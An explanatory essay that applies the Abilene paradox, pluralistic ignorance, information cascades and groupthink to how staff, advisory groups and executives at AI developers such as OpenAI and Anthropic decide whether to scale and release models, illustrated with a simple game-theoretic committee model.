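# The Abilene paradox and false consensus in AI developers' decisions to scale and release models

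## What the Abilene paradox is, and who approves a model at an AI developer

In the Abilene paradox, a group takes a course that most of its members privately oppose, because each thinks the others favour it. The name comes from Jerry Harvey, a professor of management science at George Washington University. *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) tells the story of a family outing that nobody in the family wanted, and argues that companies and governments often make the same mistake. Later writers have applied the idea to software projects, a lawsuit at a Ugandan business school and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

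AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly face two decisions to which the idea might apply. A scaling decision is whether to train a larger or more capable model, or to continue such training. A release decision is whether to give customers or the public access to a model. Either could go the way of the family outing if everyone involved would rather wait but thinks the others are impatient. This would be hard to show, because one would have to know each person's private view, meaning what they would choose if the decision were theirs and nobody knew how they chose. One would also have to know their second-order beliefs, meaning what they thought their colleagues wanted. Minutes and press releases usually record only what people said.

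### The trip from Coleman

The story begins on a July Sunday in Coleman, Texas. It was 104 degrees Fahrenheit and the wind was blowing dust through the house, but Harvey, his wife and her parents were comfortable enough with a fan, cold lemonade and a game of dominoes. Then his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner at a cafeteria. Harvey's wife called it a great idea. Harvey dreaded the drive in a 1958 Buick without air conditioning, but he thought he was the only one with doubts. He said it sounded good to him and he hoped his mother-in-law wanted to go, and she answered that of course she did.

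They got home four hours and 106 miles later, exhausted, after a bad meal. Harvey broke the silence by calling it a great trip. His mother-in-law admitted that she would rather have stayed at home and had gone only because the other three were so enthusiastic. Harvey and his wife each protested that they had gone along to please the others. The father-in-law spoke last. He said he had never wanted to go either, and had suggested the trip because he thought his visitors might be bored.

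The father-in-law's part in the story matters for companies. A proposal is normally good evidence that the person making it wants the plan, but his was based only on what he had guessed about his guests.

Harvey draws six symptoms from the episode and matches them to the family:

| Symptom | Counterpart in the story |
|---|---|
| Members privately agree about the situation they are in | All four were enjoying the porch, the lemonade and the dominoes |
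| Members privately agree about what to do | More of the same would have satisfied everyone |
| Members fail to tell one another what they want, and often say the opposite | Each of them spoke up for Abilene |
| Acting on this false information, they decide together on something they do not want | They drove to Abilene |
| They become angry, form small groups of allies and blame others, often whoever is in charge | Back home they argued over who the "culprits" were |
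| If they do not deal with the cause, the cycle repeats with greater intensity | The family escaped this stage, mainly because they realised what had happened |

Harvey writes that all six were present in his family, but by his own account it stopped at the fifth.

He also gives a business example, which is closer to an AI developer's situation than the family on the porch is. At a small industrial company he calls Ozyx, a consultant spoke privately to the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager about an expensive project. Each expected it to fail because the necessary technology did not exist, and each thought that continuing could ruin the company, but none had told the others. The president worried that the vice-president had staked his reputation on the project, and the vice-president expected the president to fire him for questioning it. The research manager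 thought his superiors were committed, so he wrote ambiguous progress reports, slanted towards good news. Everyone at the budget meeting supported continuing the project for another year. No one confronted the problem until about eight months later, when it was nearly too late, and the company went on to miss a payroll.

Information travelled up the ranks at Ozyx in writing, so a manager who shaded a report could mislead the people above him even if they read it carefully. The consultant got the three private views separately, before the meeting, and that sort of evidence would settle the question elsewhere. However, Harvey only summarizes these interviews, and he later had doubts about how much his stories prove.

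### Wrong guesses and silence

In a commentary published with a later reprint of Harvey's article, Harvard Business School professor Rosabeth Moss Kanter splits the paradox into two problems. The first, which she calls a problem of data, is that people guess wrongly what others think. She identifies this with what social scientists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view that each wrongly believes few others hold. The second, which she calls a problem of risk, is that people find it easier or safer to keep their own opinion to themselves.

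The Abilene paradox requires people both to misjudge their colleagues' views and to hide their own. Suppose ten people must advise on a release, and seven of them would privately prefer to wait. If each of the seven thinks almost nobody else wants to wait, but they all speak freely, they will discover their mistake within minutes. If they instead know that all seven want to wait, but keep quiet because they fear their boss, the group will announce an agreement that does not exist, though nobody has misread a colleague. Better information about colleagues' opinions would correct the mistake in the first case but do little in the second.

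A false consensus is public agreement that does not match the members' private views, and either a wrong guess or a well-founded fear can produce one. The false-consensus effect, despite its similar name, is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view, which is nearly the opposite of pluralistic ignorance. In the group of ten, the doubters who each think they have at most one ally underestimate their numbers, while the three who want to release and assume that nine of the ten agree with them overestimate theirs. The two errors reinforce each other in this example because the confident minority talks as if it were the majority and the doubters believe it.

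The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for cases where a cohesive group's wish for unanimity overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. Harvey knew Janis's 1972 book and thought many of its examples were really cases of mismanaged agreement.

### Who tests, who recommends and who decides

This account assumes that the group makes the decision. The family on the porch did, since any of the four could probably have ended the trip by objecting. At an AI developer, the people who measure a model's dangers, the people who give advice and the person who approves the release are often different people.

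OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out the division of labour in detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025). The framework covers risks of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI defines two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level opens up a new route, and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

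The framework therefore mostly affects release decisions. At the High level it requires security controls during development, but it can stop a scaling decision only at the Critical level, where OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, which gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity.

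Before a release, every model within the framework's scope goes through automated evaluations, for which OpenAI has set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, for instance by experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways harm could occur, the protections against each and the remaining risk. Based on this report, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

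The group can only make recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes every final decision, including whether to release and how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI does not prescribe a vote anywhere in the procedure.

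OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) dates the committee to May 2024 and says it oversees major model releases. Ordinary employees have none of these powers, but they may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. They may also report concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company applies it. Employees can therefore find out what the advisers recommended, but these channels don't show them what their colleagues think.

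Parts of this arrangement shifted, or may have shifted, during 2026:

- In May OpenAI added a second document, written to satisfy Californian and European law. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient protections. It also writes down why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations and, where available and appropriate, on outside experts.
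- Who does the testing came into dispute in the summer. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.
- In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

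The advisory group and the board committee were still in place in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes three stages (research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders) and says the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. It also says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording is looser than that of April 2025, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope, but the difference may only be that a blog post is less precise.

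Outsiders also take part in testing. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo cannot publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Apollo might therefore have trouble reporting a privately held doubt, even if ten engineers had mentioned it.

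Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works under a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version in September of that year, rewrote the policy completely in February 2026, and brought version 3.3 into effect on 26 May 2026. The company now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects part of Anthropic's board, can request an external review of those reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These powers let the trust inspect Anthropic's work, but none of the changes that Anthropic lists for 2026 gives the trust or the staff a vote on a release.

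An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom employees could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. These channels are for reporting broken rules, so an employee who thinks a release complies with every rule but is still a bad idea would have to raise it some other way.

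Such doubts can arise because the tests do not settle everything, so two competent people can read the same report and privately disagree about it. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

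### Which group?

At OpenAI, one executive decides whether to release a model, on the advice of a committee, and the board can reverse the decision. This makes the Abilene paradox harder to apply, because "the group" could mean the people who decide, the people who advise them, or the whole staff.

Harvey held that when the paradox operates in an organisation with a boss, the boss unknowingly agrees with everyone else, so anybody of any rank can end it by speaking up. Ozyx meets this condition, since its president privately expected the project to fail. For a model release, the condition would require that the chief executive also would rather have held the model back, but went ahead in the belief that colleagues or the board wanted it released. If the chief executive wanted the release all along, he or she was not caught in the paradox, however unhappy everyone else was. If the others said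 they were unhappy and the chief executive overruled them, Harvey would class that as real conflict.

The paradox seems more likely to arise among the advisers. A chief executive might gladly wait if the Safety Advisory Group advised it, while most of the group's members have doubts but each supposes that the rest are satisfied. The group would then recommend release, and the executive would reasonably follow. The paradox would be entirely among the advisers, and it would mislead the executive, much as Ozyx's president would have been misled if he had believed his research manager's reports. The board could fail in the same way, by leaving in place a decision that most of its members would have reversed.

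The whole staff is the largest of these groups and the furthest from the decision. Thousands of employees might privately oppose a release, each thinking they are alone. That would be pluralistic ignorance, but it would change the outcome only if their silence kept the executive or the advisers from learning something that would have changed their choice. A poll showing that most employees would have waited would therefore not show whether anyone with the power to delay the release agreed with them.

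## How private doubt becomes public assent

Harvey had the story of the drive to Abilene before he had an explanation for it. He first told it publicly in a talk on 9 October 1971, having thought of it two hours earlier when he needed an example of an organisation that had done something insane. By his own account, the audience liked the story much better than the rest of the speech, because he could give only a superficial explanation for such behaviour. He then wrote sixty-five pages in a week. The theory he published in 1974 came out of those pages, and it explains in five steps how people who privately doubt a decision come to agree to it publicly.

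### What the managers at Ozyx were afraid of

Harvey calls the first step "action anxiety". Members of an organisation usually know what needs doing, he argues, but the thought of doing it makes them so anxious that they do something else. At Ozyx, all three managers already expected the research project to fail, so another feasibility study would have taught them little. Harvey compares the research manager's choice to Hamlet's. The manager can endure the shame of running a nonsensical project or the fear of giving his superiors a report they won't like.

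The anxiety comes from what Harvey calls negative fantasies, people's predictions of what will happen if they speak up. The president of Ozyx imagined bad press, because the company had publicised the project widely, and worried that the vice-president would resign or that his ulcer would flare up. The vice-president imagined being fired. Harvey adds that these fantasies give people an excuse for keeping quiet. A manager who is sure that his boss would fire him for speaking need not think of himself as a coward.

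The third step is real risk, because some of the fears have a basis. Harvey accepts that a research manager who called the project a "turkey" might have lost his job. He thinks the question is how likely this was, and that people who cannot accept any risk will go along with a bad plan to avoid a small chance of something worse. He never estimates the chance, though. His examples of people who spoke up include one whose employer replied that it had enough boat rockers and fired him, and another who won a promotion.

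Harvey traces all this to the fear of separation. He regards ostracism as one of the most powerful punishments, and thinks solitary confinement works more through loneliness than through physical hardship. His best example is from the Watergate scandal. Herbert Porter, a member of President Nixon's White House staff, told a Senate committee that he had felt qualms about the campaign's dirty tricks but had "kind of drifted along", for fear of group pressure and of "not being a team player".

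This part of the theory fits Porter better than it fits Harvey's family. Nobody on the porch in Coleman seems to have feared exile. The father-in-law wanted his guests to enjoy themselves, and Harvey's wife wanted to be sociable. Kindness may be enough to start the trip, and there is a little experimental support for this. In 2023, Flores, Mannahan and Sohn ran an online experiment with more than 600 participants and found that people who cared more about how their choices affected others were more likely to end up in an Abilene paradox, especially if they were not the first to speak.

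The last step is a reversal of risk and certainty. People keep quiet to avoid a possible separation, but their silence makes one almost certain, because the bad plan fails and they blame each other. Ozyx went through two years of cutbacks, and its most competent technical staff resigned. Harvey traces the mistake to a competitive, mobile culture that gives people much more experience of loneliness than of connection. He doesn't test this, and it's hard to see how a general feature of American life could explain why some committees make this mistake and others don't.

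Silence is also probably not always a mistake for the person who keeps it. Someone who objects faces the consequences alone and immediately, while the harm from a failed project comes later and falls on many people. One of Harvey's examples is an employee who said nothing until "the whole thing exploded and Joe got fired", and then received a good performance review. He felt lousy about it but kept his job. An adviser who stays silent about a bad model release might bear even less of the harm, since much of it would fall on people outside the company. Such an adviser could have doubts that prove correct and still never suffer the separation that Harvey predicts.

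### Reading other people's silence

Harvey's steps explain why a doubter who feels alone keeps quiet, but they don't explain very well why she feels alone. Each of the three managers at Ozyx pretended to be optimistic in meetings and believed the other two were sincere. This is odd, because each knew from his own case that someone can praise a project while expecting it to fail.

In 1987 the psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland tested a possible answer. They suspected that people accept fear of embarrassment as a sufficient reason for their own behaviour but not for anyone else's. They ran three experiments:

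- In the first, people rated themselves and an average other person on a series of traits. They thought they had more of the traits that make a person socially inhibited.
- In the second, each participant had the chance to do something that might be useful but might also be embarrassing, and then estimated how many others would do it. Participants avoided it themselves and overestimated the percentage of others who went ahead.
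- In the third, the experimenters put groups in the same situation.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which participants could ask the experimenter for help with a confusing assignment, but doing so was embarrassing. Confused participants who admitted that embarrassment had kept them from asking still thought that the others hadn't asked because they understood the assignment.

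*A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes another error with the same result. A person in a meeting can see her colleagues' faces but not her own, and she tends to assume that her unease shows. Psychologists call this the illusion of transparency. In experiments, people have overestimated how easily others could detect their lies and how much their disgust at a foul drink showed. A doubter on a safety committee who thinks she looks worried, and who sees six calm faces around her, will conclude that the other six are calmer than she is.

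Doubters who want to avoid a scene also often express their disapproval mildly and believe that everybody understood it. In one of the studies that *A century of pluralistic ignorance* cites, managers overestimated how clearly they had given negative feedback, but made no such mistake about positive feedback. The research manager at Ozyx may likewise have thought his doubts were clear, but his reports were ambiguous enough for his superiors to "interpret them to suit themselves", and they did. At an AI developer, a tester might write that further evaluation would be valuable and mean it as an objection, while the executive who reads it takes it as a routine comment.

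Something similar may have happened in the meeting where Gordon Liddy proposed bugging the Watergate building. Jeb Magruder testified that he thought all three men who heard the plan were appalled, and that John Mitchell had indicated "in an understated way" that it was not acceptable. Mitchell later approved it. Asked what it would have taken to decide against the plan, Magruder said not much, and that if he had fought it vigorously, "any of us could have had the plan cancelled". Harvey uses the reply to show that one objector could have stopped the plan.

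All of these mistakes happen among people who can watch one another. In a workforce of thousands nobody can watch everybody, and *A century of pluralistic ignorance* treats the errors that result as a separate phenomenon, caused by hearing from people who are not typical. In prisons, the guards and prisoners with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, so both groups thought their peers less sympathetic to the other side than they were. A 1972 study found that Vassar College students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, because the most liberal were also the loudest. A loud minority can then cause the first kind of mistake too. If an engineer keeps quiet because she thinks everyone wants to ship the model, she seems happy to ship it to the colleague at the next desk, who then has one more reason to think everyone agrees.

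### A committee of seven

An invented committee shows roughly how pessimistic about her colleagues a doubter has to be before she keeps quiet. Its seven members decide by majority whether to release a model, and all seven privately oppose the release. A member who objects gains b = 10 if her objection stops the release and loses c = 4, in goodwill or promotion prospects, if it fails. If she keeps quiet and votes yes, she gets 0.

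If p is her chance of success, objecting is worth 10p − 4(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(b + c), which is 4/14, or about 0.29.

To win she needs four votes including her own. At least three of the other six must therefore share her doubt, and the model assumes that anyone who shares it will follow her once she has spoken. Suppose she thinks that any given colleague has doubts with probability q, independently of the others. Then

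p = 1 − (1 − q)⁶ − 6q(1 − q)⁵ − 15q²(1 − q)⁴

The three terms after the 1 are the chances that none, exactly one, or exactly two of her colleagues agree with her.

If q is 0.2, those chances are about 0.26, 0.39 and 0.25, so p is about 0.10. An objection would lose her 2.6 on average, so she votes for release. The other six reason the same way, and the vote is unanimous. But every colleague shared her doubts, and she would have won by seven votes to none if she had spoken.

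If q is 0.4, p rises to about 0.46 and an objection is worth about 2.4 on average, so someone objects and the release fails. Objecting breaks even at a q of about 0.32. Little pessimism is needed to keep a member quiet, since at q = 0.3 she doesn't object even though she expects nearly two of her six colleagues to be on her side.

Raising the cost of a failed objection moves the break-even point up:

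| Cost of a failed objection (c) | Chance of success needed | Break-even q | Result if q = 0.2 | Result if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 | Someone objects | Someone objects |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.32 | Unanimous release | Someone objects |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Unanimous release | Unanimous release |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.51 | Unanimous release | Unanimous release |

In a punitive workplace, with c at 20, a member keeps quiet even if she thinks each colleague is as likely as not to agree with her. People there can therefore keep quiet without being very wrong about each other's views. In a forgiving workplace, with c at 1, people object even if they think only one colleague in five shares their doubts.

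Silence here requires both fear and misjudgement, because the example assumes that only a failed objection is penalised. A member who knows that all six colleagues agree with her is certain to win, so she will speak up however large the penalty c is. Suppose instead that she incurs c whether she wins or loses, because a superior remembers who made trouble. She will now object only if 10p is greater than c, so if c is above 10 she will keep quiet even when she knows that everybody agrees with her. The committee would vote unanimously for a release that all seven members oppose, even though none of them has misread a colleague. This is what Kanter called the problem of risk, without the problem of data.

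The result also depends heavily on the assumption that doubters follow the first objector. If each doubter follows with a probability of only 0.75, a member with q = 0.4 can count on each colleague with a probability of just 0.3, and she goes back to keeping quiet. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* gives a reason to question the assumption. It describes hypothetical students who plan a night of heavy drinking that none of them wants. If they talked about it, they might discover that they would all prefer table tennis. But they might also shape what they say to fit the consensus they expect, and the discussion would then confirm the mistake.

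The voting rule matters as well. If two allies were enough to hold back a release instead of three, p at q = 0.2 would be about 0.34 and somebody would speak. In OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the chair can settle a question without a vote, so a member would mainly have to guess what the chair thinks. She could misjudge everyone else and still act the same way.

The assumption that the colleagues' doubts are independent matters less. If she thinks that either all six share her doubt or none of them does, then p equals q, and the break-even point falls from 0.32 to 0.29.

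The low q seems hardest to justify. The members of a committee read the same test results, so if the results worried her, she has some reason to think they worried her colleagues too. The false-consensus effect should raise her estimate further. But silence can lower it. Suppose she starts at q = 0.4, which is high enough for her to object, but waits a few minutes in case somebody else goes first. She thinks a colleague with doubts would have a one-half chance of speaking up in that time, but nobody does. By Bayes' rule, her estimate for each colleague falls to (0.4 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.25, and her chance of success falls to about 0.17, so she decides to keep quiet. Her mistake was to assume that colleagues with doubts were that likely to speak, when they were waiting for the same reason she was.

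### When the early speakers change minds

A committee can also reach a unanimous and badly mistaken decision without anyone hiding anything. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens through information cascades. People decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not the evidence they had. At some point it becomes reasonable to ignore one's own evidence and follow the others.

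Suppose again that there are seven members, who start with no leaning either way, and that each has separately tested the model with a test that gives the right answer two times in three. The first two report that the model is safe. The third member's test points to danger, but she counts two results against one and sincerely reports that the model is probably safe, at odds of two to one. The fourth member learns nothing from her report, because she would have said "safe" whatever her test had shown. He is therefore in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. If the last five tests all pointed to danger, the seven results together would favour danger by eight to one, but the committee would still approve the release unanimously.

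People in a cascade end up believing what they say. If asked in confidence, all seven members would favour release, whereas everyone on the Abilene committee would oppose it. To find the problem in a cascade, someone would have to ask each member what her own test had shown before the meeting began.

Real meetings probably involve both persuasion and pretence. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants predicted what a series of speakers would say about two designs and what they would privately think. The speakers initially preferred the blue design but faced pressure towards the yellow one. In a "popular" version, where social status came into play, participants expected the speakers to vote for yellow while still privately preferring blue. They also expected private opinion to shift towards yellow, by more than in an anonymous version but by less than the votes. In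 the anonymous version, they did not expect the speakers to vote one way and think another. These are observers' predictions about other people, so they can't show how often committees behave like this. They do suggest that ordinary people can tell persuasion from pretence in other people's meetings, which makes it more puzzling that they have trouble doing so in their own.

### Directors and programmers

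Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for pluralistic ignorance among people with considerable power and something to lose. They surveyed outside directors, board members who are supposed to judge a company's strategy independently, at more than 200 medium-sized US public companies. They predicted that when a company was doing badly, its outside directors would underestimate how far their fellow directors shared their worries about the strategy. The directors would then be less likely to voice those worries at meetings, and the board would be less likely to change course. The survey data supported these predictions.

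Westphal and Bednar also found that the error depended on who sat on the board. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it was most likely where directors differed in gender, education and working background and had few friends among their colleagues. Benoît Monin, a social psychologist at Stanford, found this surprising, because people usually expect cohesive boards to be the silent ones. In the committee of seven, friends might have a better idea of each other's doubts, which would correct q, and an unsuccessful objection would probably do the objector less harm, which would lower c. But friendship could also make an objection feel like a betrayal. Monin and the researchers agreed that social ties can either encourage or discourage dissent, and that nobody had yet worked out when they do each.

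The same article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review contains a case that resembles the committee of seven quite closely. In the mid-1990s a Denver charity called PEERS was trying to legalise needle exchange, which helps prevent the spread of HIV among drug users. After the city council voted against it, one outspoken board member proposed breaking the law and running an exchange anyway. Vice-president Mary Seawell and seven other board members were uncomfortable with this, but they sat through months of meetings about how to do it. Seawell thought nobody else felt as she did. When she finally spoke up, several others quickly agreed with her.

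So the doubters did follow the first objector, as the model assumes. The objection succeeded, but the resulting turmoil between the outspoken member and the others began the decline that ended PEERS. A charity about to break the law may have been better off having the fight, but Seawell's experience suggests that successful objections can also do harm. PEERS also differs from the family in Coleman in that the man who made the proposal really wanted it. A false consensus still formed because the other eight took each other's silence for agreement.

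*Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* (2010) gives the same explanation for why stock analysts, who don't sit on a board together, kept reacting favourably when companies announced plans to buy back their own shares.

Software development is closer to the work of an AI company, but the main study of the paradox there is much smaller. In *The impact of the Abilene Paradox on double-loop learning* (2007), John McAvoy and Tom Butler used participant observation to study one project team as it adopted Extreme Programming, a software development method with its own values and techniques. They distinguish single-loop learning, which is learning to do a task well, from double-loop learning, which is learning to judge whether it is the right task. Extreme Programming should encourage double-loop learning, but it didn't in this team. McAvoy and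 Butler blame the desire to conform, which led members into decisions that went against what they personally wanted or believed.

They trace this desire to the way the team had come together as a group, and trace that to the social values of Extreme Programming. Cohesion produced the silence in this team, whereas friendship reduced it on the boards Westphal and Bednar studied. The settings may explain the difference, since outside directors meet occasionally and programmers work side by side all day. The methods could equally explain it, because a researcher who watches a single team has nothing to compare it with. AI developers have both close-knit teams of engineers and boards with outside members, so neither finding automatically applies to them.

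### Doubts that people remember afterwards

By 1988 Harvey's article had been made into a film, and he had received many letters about similar decisions, from couples who had married when they wanted to stay single and parishioners who had put up church buildings that none of them wanted. Yet he wrote in an epilogue to the reprint that he "cannot prove scientifically that the Abilene Paradox actually occurs". He conceded that his in-laws might have wanted to go and changed their stories once they were miserable in Abilene. He was certain only that he had not wanted to go and that he had driven the car.

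This concession matters more than its joking tone suggests. Nearly all the evidence in the original article comes from people who said, after something had gone wrong, that they had been against it all along. The Watergate witnesses had strong reason to tell the Senate that they had never liked the plan, and Harvey admits that he had no access to their private conversations. His correspondents' accounts have a similar problem, because people write to an expert on bad group decisions about decisions that turned out badly. They don't write about a dull trip that everybody wanted, or a good one that nobody had wanted beforehand. Ozyx is better evidence because the consultant interviewed people before the budget meeting, although Harvey only summarizes those interviews.

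A more careful study, of a lawsuit in Uganda, has the same difficulty. In 2006 the staff association of Makerere University Business School voted to sue the Ministry of Education, with each member contributing to the legal costs. Vincent Bagire interviewed 68 employees. Most told him that they had never considered a lawsuit to be the solution but had thought that the others strongly supported it. Bagire asked about both private views and beliefs about colleagues, as a test of the paradox requires. But he asked after the vote, when the members had legal costs to pay and a good reason to remember having opposed the lawsuit.

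Harvey illustrates what better evidence would look like with a scene from old Westerns, in which a sheriff with a single pistol turns back an armed lynch mob. He suggests that an investigator who questioned the mob anonymously would "probably" find that few of them wanted a hanging, that each thought the others did, and that each feared punishment for holding back. He says "probably" because he had no such survey. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, similarly argues that to show pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to measure people's private views and compare them with the views they attribute to those around them.

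Miller and McFarland's later experiments asked people about their own reasons and other people's in a situation set up for the study, so they did not rely on anyone's memory of an old quarrel. They are strong evidence that people misread behaviour identical to their own. But each participant was deciding whether to ask for help, and no group was choosing a course of action that its members opposed. Westphal and Bednar come closer to studying a collective decision, and they draw on more than 200 companies rather than one person's account. Even so, a director who fills in a questionnaire when the company is already struggling may report more doubt than he had when the strategy was new. Directors can also underestimate their colleagues' doubts when only a minority has them, which would not be an Abilene paradox because most of the board would still support the strategy.

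McAvoy and Butler observed the team while it was making its mistakes, which removes much of the hindsight problem. But one has to trust their interpretation of what the programmers privately wanted.

The study that best matches Harvey's description of a group voting against its own wishes was published in 1931, more than forty years before his article. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* recounts how Daniel Katz surveyed American college students about admitting racial minorities to their fraternities. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection, yet they consistently voted to keep minorities out. They wrongly believed that most other members objected. The students may not have been honest with Katz, since a person who votes to exclude others may prefer to tell a researcher that he did it for his friends' sake.

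*A century of pluralistic ignorance* points out that people who go along with a supposed majority sometimes come to agree with it, so that an imaginary norm becomes real. Others keep paying lip service and feel alienated from the group. Because private views can change in this way, the timing of any inquiry is important. If a release went badly, staff who had been in favour of it might remember having had doubts. If it went well, some who had privately opposed it might sincerely report, a year later, that they had supported it from the beginning.

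## Telling false consensus from groupthink and from other explanations

Irving Janis published a better-known explanation of disastrous group decisions in 1972, two years before Harvey's article. He compared four American policy failures (the neglected defence of Pearl Harbor, the crossing of the 38th parallel in the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam) with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that the advisers behind the failures had cared more about staying united than about getting the answer right. Harvey and Janis were both explaining how a group of capable people can agree to something foolish. The usual view is that they differ over whether the group's members believed in what they agreed to.

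### What Janis proposed

In Janis's model, certain conditions make a group too eager to agree. This eagerness shows up as a set of symptoms, which accompany defects in how the group decides, and those defects make a bad outcome more likely. Esser recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), a review of the research, that Janis began with four conditions: a cohesive group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred solution, and no methodical procedure for reaching decisions. By 1982, Janis had added a shared ideology, a stressful external threat and low self-esteem.

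His eight symptoms are:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- collective rationalization, in which members explain warnings away
- a belief that the group is inherently moral
- stereotyped views of outsiders
- direct pressure on anyone who dissents
- self-censorship by members with doubts
- an illusion of unanimity
- "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to keep unwelcome information out

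Most of the defects are failures to investigate. The group considers too few alternatives and objectives, neglects the risks of its preferred option, and never reconsiders the options it rejected. It gathers little information, reads it selectively, and makes no contingency plans.

There is little evidence that the conditions for groupthink produce bad decisions, so it means little that an AI developer can easily be described as meeting them. Its staff may share a sense of mission, confidentiality limits what they can discuss with outsiders, and rival companies supply the external threat.

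### How the model fared in tests

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies since Janis introduced the idea, or roughly one a year. They attributed the small number partly to the model's ambiguity. On a strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the conditions hold, while on an additive reading it gets worse with each further condition. They knew of no published evidence for either reading. The findings fit better with a third reading, in which the result depends on the combination of conditions in each situation, but this reading is so loose that it rules out very little.

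Studies of historical cases have generally supported Janis's theory. In the most thorough one that Esser reviews, from 1992, Philip Tetlock and four colleagues examined ten decisions. They scored how historians had described each group and compared the scores with ideal profiles of groupthink and careful decision-making. All seven of Janis's own cases came out as he had classified them. The analysis also supported his claim that faulty procedures lead to a search for agreement, which in turn leads to the symptoms of groupthink and to defects in decision-making. It did not support two of his proposed conditions for groupthink, cohesion and a stressful situation. The result for cohesion is a problem for the theory because Janis considered it the most important condition.

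The historians knew how each decision had ended, so these cases have the same hindsight problem as Harvey's letters from unhappy couples. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, and Esser reviewed eleven of them. Cohesion again had little effect. In three of the experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, which is consistent with what Westphal and Bednar found about friendships on company boards. Leadership mattered more, since groups with a directive or power-seeking leader usually brought up fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. But according to Turner and Pratkanis, few experiments produced worse decisions, which are what the theory is meant to explain.

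The link between groupthink and bad outcomes is also loose. Esser describes a study of 19 international crises in which more defects in an American president's decision process were associated with worse results for the United States. Yet Tetlock's team found that the attempts to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez from Cambodian forces in 1975 and the American hostages in Iran in 1980 did not fit the groupthink pattern, and both had embarrassing results. The jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, which the researchers mostly credited to its methodical procedure. It would therefore be a mistake to infer groupthink at an AI developer from a release that went wrong or from a close-knit team.

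Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, tested the groupthink model in ordinary businesses. They surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team picked a crisis from the past year, and its members separately answered questions about it, covering six of the eight groupthink symptoms. The symptoms did not rise and fall together the way they should if groupthink were a single condition. The usual measure of this, which is close to 1 when items move together, was only 0.25.

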